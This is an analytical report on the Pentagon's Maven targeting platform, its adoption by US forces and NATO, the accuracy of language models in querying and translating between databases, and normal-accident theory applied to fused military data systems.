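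After the strike, the officer can watch the result through the same sensor feeds, and analysts can store their damage assessments in Maven. This replaces another manual handover from the firing unit back to the analysts. Watching the feeds falls under the "see" degree, while storing an assessment writes to Maven's own records. A wrong assessment may leave a working launcher free to fire or cause a second strike on one that is already destroyed.

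### What the speed figures measure

In the best-known comparison, from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell in the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

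The comparison is not a controlled test. The exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, while the Iraq cell used the technology of its time in a real war. The CSIS article cites the same result, so it isn't independent evidence.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed. If 20 people split those decisions equally and each decided alone, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

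The largest figures come from the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it says was ten times what was possible before. Stanley later said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), an average of about 342 a day, or about a third of the first day's rate.

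Software is unlikely to explain that difference. Planners can prepare targets before a war starts, and later strikes depend on how many aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets remain. Stanley himself asked whether American supply chains could support such a pace for months or years. The totals measure what the whole force did with Maven's help, and nobody has published an estimate of how many strikes there would have been without the system.

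Stanley also said that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. This figure is easier to connect to the software because Maven was meant to shorten that delay, but it too comes from the official whose office runs the platform.

All these figures measure output or speed. They do not show how many targets analysts identified correctly, how many strikes hit the intended target or how many civilians died. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, which is possible if analysts spend less time gathering data and more time checking it. But commanders could instead use the saved time to strike more targets. Finding out which happened would require error rates from before and after Maven was introduced.

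### From five commands to 100,000 users

In 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for the Maven prototype. It initially covered five combatant commands, responsible for the Middle East, Europe, the Indo-Pacific, North America and military transport, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command was using Maven by March 2026.

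On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with a place in the Pentagon's budget. In his memo, Feinberg said this would provide stable funding. He also moved oversight to Stanley's office, which had already been paying for the licences. Officials had until the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, a timetable that DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) described as ambitious. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

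Maven's funding and management have continued to grow. The fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system. Vincent reports in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* that the Pentagon appointed a new programme director in the summer, though some sources questioned the early effects. In November the department renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, Newsroom America reported.

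Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. At a conference Harper covered in September 2026, a senior Pentagon official said the number had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, and linked the increase to the Iran war. The figure does not measure how often people use the platform or how many of them can order strikes.

Since 1 October, the Marine Corps has offered Maven accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the units covered, on any network they are allowed to access. The Coast Guard is also pursuing Maven, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

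Defense One reports that the Pentagon is extending Maven to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets. The Iran war had shown that planners needed a 90-day picture of their munitions. In principle, an officer choosing a missile could then see what stock would remain for the following month. A wrong stock figure could then also change which weapon the software recommends. Stanley said in September that the department was good at tactical uses but not yet at connecting this wider set of data.

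Maven also has language-model tools, and in 2026 the Pentagon moved to replace their main supplier. A project named Agent Network aims to put AI agents into command and control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

NATO finalised its purchase of a version of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to a statement from its communications agency, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025). A year later, two NATO headquarters had the software and a third was due to receive it. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes James Morley, the third headquarters' deputy commander, as saying they were "at the foothills" of understanding what it could do and reports that he said they needed to be careful about how they put data in and took it out.

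NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with approval for use on classified networks. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026) reports that staff had built more than 50 applications in it by then. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that the program's director told a conference his team had connected 15 systems in under a year and wanted to link sensors and weapons across member countries.

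Palantir supplies both NATO and the United States, but NATO keeps its data on its own servers, so the two do not automatically share records. Some NATO members have doubts about relying on Palantir. The French army tested its own AI-powered command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise, and the Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative within two years.

Poland made the opposite choice in November 2026. *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Polish version of Maven will operate under the name Saturn. *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026) reports that the contract is worth $300 million over five years and covers logistics, cyberdefence, training, reconnaissance and command. Polish officers will have Saturn at home and NATO's version in allied headquarters, so Poland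 and NATO will have to agree on which records may pass between them.

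## How does a language model connect systems that were not built for each other?

Before Maven can use a new database, an engineer has to work out what its fields mean and map them onto Maven's ontology. A language model can do some of this work when somebody asks a question. The model can use a description of the database to write a query, read the result and explain it in English, even if nobody has prepared the database for it.

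A language model connects separate systems through the tool calls described earlier. After each call, the surrounding software adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model produces an answer or the software reaches a limit. If no tool has returned a fact that the answer needs, the answer may state that the fact is missing, use information from the model's training, or include a made-up fact.

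### Three jobs

A model can do three jobs between systems: interface, translator and coordinator. Products often combine them, but each can go wrong separately.

As an interface, the model turns ordinary language into input a system accepts. Many databases take queries in SQL (Structured Query Language), in which the user names tables, columns and conditions. An officer who doesn't know SQL depends on an application and can ask only the questions its programmers foresaw and built buttons for.

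A language model can translate between systems by converting one system's data into another's format. STITCHES makes the same conversion with formulas that engineers agree on and write. A language model can propose these formulas by comparing field names, sample values and any documentation.

As a coordinator, the model chooses which systems to use and in what order, and decides what to do when one returns something unexpected, such as an empty list. Previously, a staff officer with a telephone did most of this work.

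### One question, three databases

Suppose a logistics officer asks, "Which airfields within 500 km can refuel a C-130 tomorrow?" The C-130 is a transport aircraft. The answer depends on three databases, each run by a different office. One holds the positions and runways of airfields, another holds fuel stocks, and the third holds closure notices. As coordinator, the model might plan six steps.

| Step | Main job | A possible mistake |
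|---|---|---|
| 1. Settle what the question means | Interface | Measuring 500 km from the officer's desk instead of from the aircraft |
| 2. Find airfields in range with a long enough runway | Interface | Swapping latitude and longitude |
| 3. Match each airfield to its fuel record | Translator | Confusing two airfields with similar names |
| 4. Check that there is enough jet fuel | Translator | Reading gallons as litres |
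| 5. Check for closures tomorrow | Interface | Using the local date when the notices use universal time |
| 6. Combine the results | Coordinator | Treating a missing record as an empty tank |

Say the airfield database returns four airfields. It identifies them by four-letter airport codes, whereas the fuel database uses supply account numbers, so the model has to match them by name. It matches three of the four. The aircraft needs 15,000 litres. One airfield's record reads 5,000, but the column is in US gallons, so the airfield has about 18,900 litres, which is enough. The notices then show that another of the three will be closed. A good answer names the two remaining airfields and adds that the model could not find a fuel record for the fourth. Otherwise, the officer would assume the fourth airfield had no fuel.

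People make some of the same mistakes as language models. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, describes a query that human experts wrote as part of the answer key for a test of language models. The query was meant to find the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. The database expected the longitude first, but the experts put the latitude first, which moved the point to north-western Ukraine. Both are valid locations, so the software would not detect an error.

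If each of the six steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the whole answer is right about 89% of the time (0.98^6). To get 99% of answers right, each step would have to be right about 99.8% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an officer who makes six telephone calls.

Real errors are not independent, which can help or hurt. If a query returns no airfields at all, the model can suspect a mistake and try again, so it often corrects errors that have obvious results. But a fuel figure in the wrong unit looks like any other number and can reach the final answer unnoticed. Asking the question again may not expose the error, because the model may misread the column in the same way each time.

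### The case for connecting everything

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that models could make almost any two digital services work together. A "walled garden" is a service whose owner keeps outsiders from connecting to it freely. Engineers have to write and test an adapter for each connection and repair it whenever either side changes, so many useful connections never get built. They reason that a language model can read the descriptions of both services and write the adapter itself, which removes most of that work.

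Marro and Torr argue that when a service has no interface for programs (API), an agent can use the same screen as a person, reading the page, filling in boxes and clicking buttons. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can reproduce any computer interaction open to a human. Owners would then gain little by refusing to provide an API. Marro and Torr call the result universal interoperability and expect it to be cheap and effectively unavoidable.

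They support this with results from WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites. The best success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to about 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

If this argument is right, a model lets people wait to build a link until someone asks a question that requires it. The choice between linking systems in pairs and linking them through a hub would then matter much less, because both require somebody to build the links in advance. An agent could also, in principle, get around suppliers who control an old system's API by reading the screen that soldiers already use.

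But Marro and Torr write about commercial internet services, where the main barriers are engineering costs, business incentives and terms of service. They don't address networks that a military has separated to protect secrets. Their second claim is also hard to disprove because it covers only "sufficiently advanced" agents, so any failure can be blamed on the agent not being advanced enough. Someone planning an operation needs to know how often today's agents get a particular connection right.

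They also consider a rival view, that reliable exchange needs carefully checked ontologies rather than mappings improvised by a model. They reply that experts are slow to write and agree on such standards, so it is best to use ontologies where they exist and let models fill the gaps. Maven does something similar. They accept that a model may invent a mapping or omit a field, which would corrupt data without warning, and that a small change to a web page can break a connection in ways that are hard to trace. They regard these as solvable engineering problems.

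### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), published by Anthropic in 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to connect to tools and data. The owner of a system runs a small program, called a server, which lists each available tool's name, description and inputs. Any application that follows the protocol can fetch the list and let its model call the tools.

Like a hub, a shared protocol reduces the number of connectors needed. Connecting five AI applications to 20 systems one by one takes 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each system needs only one, for a total of 25. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) instead lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Marro and Torr see a risk that standards that began inside single companies could create new dependence, though Google has since transferred its protocol to the non-profit Linux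 Foundation.

MCP standardises how to make a request, but not what the data mean. Link 16 standardises both, so every system on the network uses the same field and unit for a target's altitude. If an MCP server describes a tool only as returning the fuel stock at a site, the model has to infer the unit. Leaving the meaning of data open makes new systems much easier to add than on Link 16, but nobody can be sure beforehand that every model will interpret their data correctly.

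### How often models get queries right

Researchers usually test a language model as an interface by giving it a question and a database, then comparing its result with a reference answer. The BIRD benchmark, from *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* (2023), contains questions about 95 databases, with untidy values left in place. Data engineers and database students together scored about 93%. GPT-4 scored 55% in 2023, the best system had reached 72% by July 2024, and the leading score in 2026 is about 82%.

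Scores have risen faster on a harder test, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2025), which uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. On its main set of 547 questions, a simple agent using OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 24%, and by May 2026 the leading system scored 90%. Much of the difference comes from the software around the model, so a military needs both good software and a good model to query its databases well. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the test's simple agent scored 26%, while a system that the Chinese company Meituan built with a model from the same family scored 61%.

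However, errors in the answer key can make these scores too low. Jin and colleagues found errors in 66% of 121 Spider 2.0 questions whose reference queries were public, and in 53% of a 498-question subset of BIRD. They also checked a sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that contained errors and tested five systems again. One system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from fourth place to first.

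A benchmark score can also be too high. XLANG Lab published the answers to Spider 2.0 in 2024 so that developers could check their own systems, but developers can also use them to adjust a system until it matches the answers, including the wrong ones. The organisers have corrected some questions since Jin and colleagues did their check, so the 66% figure may no longer hold. But the 90% score is still weak evidence of how well a system would do on a database it has never seen.

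The airfield question is more like those in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies building agents to query their data, then wrote 104 questions with the same difficulties. Every question needs at least two databases, and some need six. In 73% of them, the agent must match identifiers that differ between databases, such as a book listed as "bid_123" in one and "bref_123" in another.

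The best of the three agents in the main test used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 70% correctly at least once in five tries. The same agent can therefore answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and an officer who asks only once cannot tell which answer they got. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

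Ma and colleagues attribute about 90% of the wrong answers to a bad plan or a badly executed one, and few to a failure to find the right tables. In one case, an agent searched medical records for the word "male" and also counted every patient recorded as "female", because "female" contains "male". These shares are approximate, since another language model sorted the errors into categories, and a person who checked 30 of its verdicts fully agreed with 20.

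GPT-5.5 averaged about 16 runs per question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 30. If each run had a 98% chance of being right and the answer depended on all 16, the answer would be right about 72% of the time. But many runs are exploratory, such as checking which columns a table has, and an error in one of those doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong.

The scoring was also lenient, because a list passed if it contained every correct item, even if it contained wrong ones too. In the airfield example, an agent that named both usable airfields and added a third with no fuel would have passed, even though that answer could send a pilot there.

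Ma and colleagues gave some agents hints about faults in the data. The hints changed average scores by only a few points, but they changed how agents worked on one set of government contracts. Agents with hints spent many calls repairing damaged contract numbers, while agents without them never found the damage, finished sooner and gave wrong answers. A quick reply can therefore mean the agent missed a problem.

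Newer results are better when the agent can search the right sources. In *SynthCorp*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (November 2026) described a Google system that simulates a company's history day by day, producing databases along with the memos and policies that explain them. They tested three models on 256 tasks. The best matched the reference answers on up to 94% of runs, after allowing for differences in format.

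Models that saw only the layout of the databases failed, because the documents contained rules that the tables did not. One memo, for example, excludes sales made at a staff discount from revenue. Retrieving a single document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, and letting the agent search in several steps added another 12 to 20. In the airfield example, a memo might reserve half of a site's fuel for medical flights. The fuel database would still show a full tank, so a model that queried it correctly but hadn't read the memo would give the wrong advice. All the models still made mistakes on harder tasks that required combining several events or working out how things stood on a past date.

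Most of these tests also supply a complete question, which officers often don't. BIRD (2025) released a successor in which the model has to clear up an ambiguous request, answer follow-up questions and sometimes change the data. The best models of the time solved about 24% of the tasks in one version and 18% in the other. Those models are old now, but with a request such as the one about airfields, a model still has to ask or guess where the 500 km starts.

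Nobody has published comparable accuracy figures for Maven. The model's task should be easier there in one respect, because the ontology has already matched identifiers and units for the sources it covers. The model can retrieve a target or an airfield as a single object instead of querying the raw tables. But if an engineer made a mistake in the mapping, the model will repeat it in a fluent answer.

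### How often models get translations right

Language models match fields about as well as people do when tables are small and simple. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 found the same matches as human data engineers in datasets of five to ten columns each. The paper covers only data held in single tables.

Larger databases are much harder. *ConStruM* (2026) tests how well models map hospital records onto a common format that medical researchers use. The best version chose the right field in 62% of 155 decisions for one database and 68% of 38 decisions for another. These tests used GPT-4.1, an older model, so a newer one might do better. Still, results on hospital records are probably a better guide to how a model would handle a logistics database than results on a table with ten columns.

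To translate data between systems, a model must choose the right fields and convert their values correctly. *SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) tested six models on ten translation tasks, such as moving weather data from an old format to a new one. The models identified the right fields almost perfectly but sometimes got the converted values wrong, so the best combination had an overall success rate of 90%. On the two hardest tasks, one of which involved converting units, the average success rate was 50% to 56%.

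A wrong value is also harder to detect than a missing field. Larsen and Moghaddam's software checks that the output has the expected fields and data types. A missing temperature fails this check, but a temperature in Celsius passes even if the receiver expects Fahrenheit, because it is still a number.

A language model can translate each message itself, or it can write a small program that does all the translating. In a comparison of the two methods, writing a program worked slightly better, with an average success rate of 83% against 77%. The program also gives the same output every time for the same input, and an engineer can read it before anyone relies on it. But if the program contains an error, it repeats the error in every message until somebody notices.

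This second method resembles the approach of STITCHES. The main difference is that with STITCHES, the engineers responsible for both systems agree on each formula, so at least two people have considered what the field means, while a model can write the formula without consulting them. Having the engineers review the formula would use up some of the time saved, but not most of it.

### What American forces use

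CSIS uses unpublished Palantir documents to describe Maven's three main language-model tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask for analysis, so it mainly acts as an interface to text. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools, so they can also coordinate. Maven Logic lets users build language-model functions without writing code, then test and release them. For instance, an officer could build a function that sorts incoming reports, and colleagues could run it without knowing how it works.

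Anthropic's Claude has powered these tools, partly because few models have been available on classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He said they can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which another company's AI detects objects, Maven takes in the detections, and users ask an agent about them in ordinary language. Here conventional software connects the systems, and the language model makes the connection easier to use.

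In Manson's book, an anonymous official at the same agency says that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published the data behind this, or said which steps the official was timing. A process can become five times faster only if the parts that speed up used to take at least 80% of the time. A fivefold speedup is plausible for staff work, since Cukor recalls that analysts spent nearly all their time gathering data. It is less plausible for the whole sequence from sighting to impact, which includes steps that a language model doesn't shorten, such as a missile's flight.

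The clearest public example of the tools in use comes from US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that the command put data specialists on its operations floor when the Iran war began. Staff brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to prototype a solution. They built about 33 applications in two weeks and connected them all to Maven, though some may not have used a language model.

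One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as messages about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the past day's movements for the commander, including how many were late. The command's data chief, Ryan Samuelson, said four or five people used to spend hours on this.

The saving is easy to believe, because the data on aircraft and cargo were already in Maven and the output was a summary. Samuelson gave no error rate. Summaries are hard to check, because someone who reads only the summary can't tell if the tool wrongly left out a cable. A person could measure how often this happens by reading a sample of the rejected cables, but the account doesn't mention such a check.

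The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, launched Agent Network in June 2026 to put AI agents into command systems. According to its release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are developing Agent Network with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

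An officer asked the airfield question. Agent Network runs without being asked a question, so its agents must also select which developments deserve a commander's attention, which adds considerably to the coordinator's job. An officer who asks a question knows roughly what kind of answer to expect and can more easily spot a strange one.

According to the Pentagon's release, Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes chatbots that advise people, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents with authority to act. By the Pentagon's account, Agent Network is the second kind. But software that offers a commander three options has already discarded others, and the commander's freedom to choose is of limited use if the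 best target or the safest course is not among the three.

Other programmes have similar aims. Drinkall lists Thunderforge, a planning system that the Pentagon commissioned from Scale AI and other companies in March 2025, and Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model that Scale AI adapted for military planning. Contracts and announcements show what officials intended to buy, but little about how well the products connect to older systems.

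Experts disagree about how much such agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can perform only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, so it will make things up when a task requires more. This is a good reason not to have a model calculate fuel use for 500 aircraft by itself. It is a weaker objection to an agent that writes a query and runs the calculation in a database, though the agent could still write the wrong query.

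Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but warned against letting a confident agent run without a log or a person responsible for it. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but said that tracking each agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

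### What a model cannot supply

A language model depends on physical communications links between systems and can't create them. If jamming cuts off a drone, nobody receives its video, and a model can't change that. The Army's budget for NGC2 reflects this, since most of it goes to communications and computing equipment. Models also add to the demand for communications, because the largest ones run in data centres. A unit that loses contact with the data centre has no model to use unless it carries a smaller one on its own computers.

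Current models are also too slow for fire control, the continuous calculation that guides a weapon to a moving target. In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, average translation time ranged from about nine seconds with the fastest model to 104 seconds with the slowest. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 2.7 km in nine seconds and 31 km in 104. Cooperative Engagement Capability, the Navy's network for sharing radar measurements, was built because even a delay of about one second is too long.

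*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) also reports that delays rule out real-time use. Its evidence is weaker because it came from asking Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about Copilot's own abilities. Copilot's suggestions also changed from one day to the next.

A model can still help engineers build a fast link. Larsen and Moghaddam's software saved a program that a model had written, then used it to translate each message in less than a millisecond without running the model again. Engineers could have a model draft such a program months before an operation, test it thoroughly and then use only the program. The model's speed would then not matter, though fire control would need far more testing than ten sample tasks.

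Being able to read two formats doesn't give a model permission to move data between them. If a database is marked NOFORN, an agent working for an Australian officer must not open it, even if the data would help both countries. The universality argument doesn't remove this restriction. An American officer with the right clearances may read screens on two separate networks, but an agent doing the same would need a connection to both, and the networks are kept separate to prevent such a connection.

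Models can, however, speed up the paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies. CSIS reports that Maven has a feature for handling these requests, including a library of disclosure policies that uses a language model. It can help staff find the rule that applies and process the request, and the software can automatically send out releasable products. An official with the authority to release the information must still approve it first.

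Finally, a model can't retrieve a fact that isn't recorded in any system it can reach. At best, an agent can report that the record is missing and suggest whom to call.

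## Why might connected systems interact in ways nobody planned?

Researchers were studying how faults spread between connected parts of nuclear plants and ships long before anyone built Maven. The best-known account is *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who began the work after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

### Complexity and coupling

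Perrow judges a system by two properties. Interactive complexity is how much its parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. Tight coupling means the system lacks slack, so a change in one part quickly forces changes in others.

He illustrates complexity with an oil tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis. The tanker scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that lay closer to the surface than the charts showed. The wreck cut open the ship where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past the seal around a shaft into the hot engine room, where it gave off gas that exploded. No designer had meant the cargo to affect the engines, and it could do so only because the two were close together.

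Separate systems can also affect each other when different offices rely on the same database record. Suppose a logistics office marks an airfield as closed because its fuel pumps are broken. The office means that aircraft can't refuel there, but software that plans rescue flights may treat the entry as meaning that aircraft can't land. The software could then send a rescue aircraft to a more distant airfield, even though each office followed its own rules.

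Perrow calls interactions linear if they follow an expected sequence or are at least easy to see. He thinks most interactions in every system are linear, with only a few exceptions even in a very complex one.

In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Engineers have to build in any backup beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise a substitute.

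Three Mile Island had both properties. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the accident. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water never arrived. A repair tag for other equipment hid the light that showed the valve's position. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

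In a complex but loosely coupled system, a strange fault surprises the operators, but they have time to work out what is happening. In a simple but tightly coupled system, a fault spreads quickly along a route that engineers could have foreseen and blocked. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, a fault can spread along an unexpected route before anyone understands it. Perrow concludes that designers can't find and remove every such combination of faults, so some accidents are unavoidable. He calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though he describes them as uncommon or even rare.

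### When safety devices add interactions

Engineers usually guard against a possible fault by adding a backup or an alarm, but each new device can itself fail or affect the rest of the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

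Two data programs could each work as intended but together hide a real threat. Suppose engineers add a filter to Maven that blocks any report with an implausible position. A faulty drone then reports that a missile launcher beside a wood is in the sea, and the filter correctly discards the report. Another program removes targets that nobody has reported for an hour, so if no other report arrives in that time, the launcher will disappear from the map.

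Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's point about backups but argue that he is too pessimistic because he considers no other engineering remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts, and these methods often cost less than backups. In the Maven example, the filter could mark the report as doubtful instead of discarding it, which would make the system easier to understand without adding another device.

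Air traffic control is an example of separation. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and limit interactions between sectors mostly to handing over aircraft. They also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before a collision. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that nuclear command systems avoided catastrophe for similar reasons, because their designers were conservative and kept software out of critical functions.

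In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) similarly favours building a system from modules, so that a failure in one doesn't cascade through the others and engineers can test each separately. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often organisations will accept such designs. A tightly connected system is usually faster or more efficient, and speed was one of the main reasons for building Maven.

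### Placing the two kinds of force

Perrow rates systems on separate scales for complexity and coupling. He rates universities as complex but loosely coupled, and military early-warning systems as complex and tightly coupled. He does not rate a force that keeps its data in separate systems or one that shares its data through a platform such as Maven, but his tests for coupling can be applied to both.

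| Perrow's test | Stovepiped force | Fused force |
|---|---|---|
| Can work wait? | Reports wait at each desk | Changes reach shared maps almost at once, but strikes wait for approval |
| Can the order of steps change? | Staff can often rearrange them | Software fixes more of the order |
| Is there another way to do the job? | Headquarters have their own tools and copies | Older tools may remain, but fewer people practise with them |
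| Is there slack in staff? | Large teams | Smaller teams that handle more targets |
| Can people improvise substitutes? | Someone can telephone or use a paper map | They still can, if they notice the fault and know whom to call |

The stovepiped force is loosely coupled overall. A single missile battery may be tightly coupled inside, but a fault in its software can affect an aircraft squadron only if several people fail to stop it. The force is moderately complex. It has few direct connections between systems, but staff can still work from conflicting copies of a target list, and bad weather or jamming can disrupt many separate systems at once.

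The fused force is more complex because a shared record can connect offices that don't know of each other. It is also more tightly coupled, but more so in some ways than others. Engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, including coupling through data, time and control (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). Data are tightly coupled because one edit changes what everyone sees, but control is looser as long as an officer has to approve each strike and has enough time to question it.

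The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) finds a similar combination in US Marine Corps doctrine, which gives junior leaders authority to decide for themselves while keeping their understanding of the situation closely aligned. This makes sense when communications fail, but if the shared picture is wrong, leaders deciding independently can all make the same mistake.

The amount of slack also changes with the pace of work. If 20 people worked at the Army's hoped-for rate, each approval would take 72 seconds, which leaves much less slack than an approval that takes an hour. A fused force could therefore become tightly coupled during a war even if its software and rules stayed the same.

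These placements are judgements, and Leveson and colleagues consider Perrow's own placements unreliable. They say he defines complexity and coupling vaguely and rates whole industries, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. For example, he classes space missions as tightly coupled, while they say spacecraft engineers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow himself admitted that he might have inferred some ratings from how often accidents happened, which would make the theory circular. The same danger applies here, because someone who already thinks Maven is dangerous will find it easy to call it tightly coupled.

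*Maven Smart System* is too broad a label for a single rating, so each link should be rated separately, by its degree of connection and by whether it needs human approval.

### Counting the possible combinations

Maven's 179 data sources form 939,929 possible triples (179 × 178 × 177 / 6), in addition to the 15,931 possible pairs already mentioned. Triples matter because some accidents happen only when three faults coincide. At Three Mile Island, the closed valve would have done little harm if the main pumps had kept running, and the operators might have found it sooner if its indicator light had been visible.

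If a team tested one combination every hour without a break, testing every pair of sources would take about 1.8 years and every triple about 107 years. Adding one more source would create 179 new pairs and 15,931 new triples. The engineers connecting it would probably check its data and the records it feeds, which would cover a small part of those new combinations.

These numbers are upper limits on how many pairs and triples of sources could interact, not predictions of accidents. Two sources interact only if a record, a calculation or a person combines their data. If each source shared records with ten others, there would be 895 interacting pairs, less than 6% of the maximum. Most of those interactions would be intended, since Maven exists to combine data, and many of the unplanned ones would be harmless.

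But the counts leave out some possible failures. One pair of sources can interact differently depending on which report arrives first or which software version is running. The 179 sources also exclude the applications that use the data and the weapons systems that receive orders. Scharre argues that complex systems in general have too many possible interactions for anyone to test them all.

Engineers could reduce the number of possible combinations by dividing the 179 sources into modules. Nine groups of 18 and one of 17, with no exchange between groups, would leave 1,513 pairs and 8,024 triples, about 90% and 99% fewer. But officers would lose many useful combinations, so a practical design would let selected data pass between groups through a few links that engineers could test thoroughly.

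### When two networks depend on each other

Physicists have used simplified networks, made of points and the links between them, to study how far a fault will spread, which counting combinations doesn't show. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computer network that controls it. The computers need electricity, and the power stations need instructions from the computers.

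Each point in one network is paired with one point in the other, and the two depend on each other. The researchers remove some points at random, along with their partners, which breaks both networks into pieces. They assume that only the largest connected piece keeps working, so every point outside it fails, and so does its partner. Those losses break up the other network further, and the process repeats until the failures stop or no points are left.

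Whether the networks survive depends on k, the average number of links each point has within its own network. For two random networks with the same k, the smallest share of points that must remain after the initial damage is

p_c = 2.4554 / k

A single random network with an average of k links per point holds together as long as more than 1 / k of its points remain. With four links per point, it can lose up to 75% of its points, while a pair of interdependent networks collapses once about 39% are gone.

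The pair also collapses more abruptly than a single network, whose working part shrinks gradually to nothing as damage increases. In the pair, about 31% of the points still work just above the threshold, and almost none do below it. A single network with the same initial damage would still have about 54% of its points working. A large part of the pair could therefore still be running shortly before the whole system fails.

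Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few very well-connected points make networks more fragile when the networks depend on each other, though they make a single network more robust. A well-connected point in one network may depend on a poorly connected point in the other. A military example would be a data server used by hundreds of applications that relies on one satellite terminal.

How much of this applies to military data systems depends on which assumptions they meet.

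| Assumption in the model | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| Each point needs one particular point in the other network | Poorly for most data sources, since a radar keeps working if Maven fails. Better for servers and the communications equipment they rely on |
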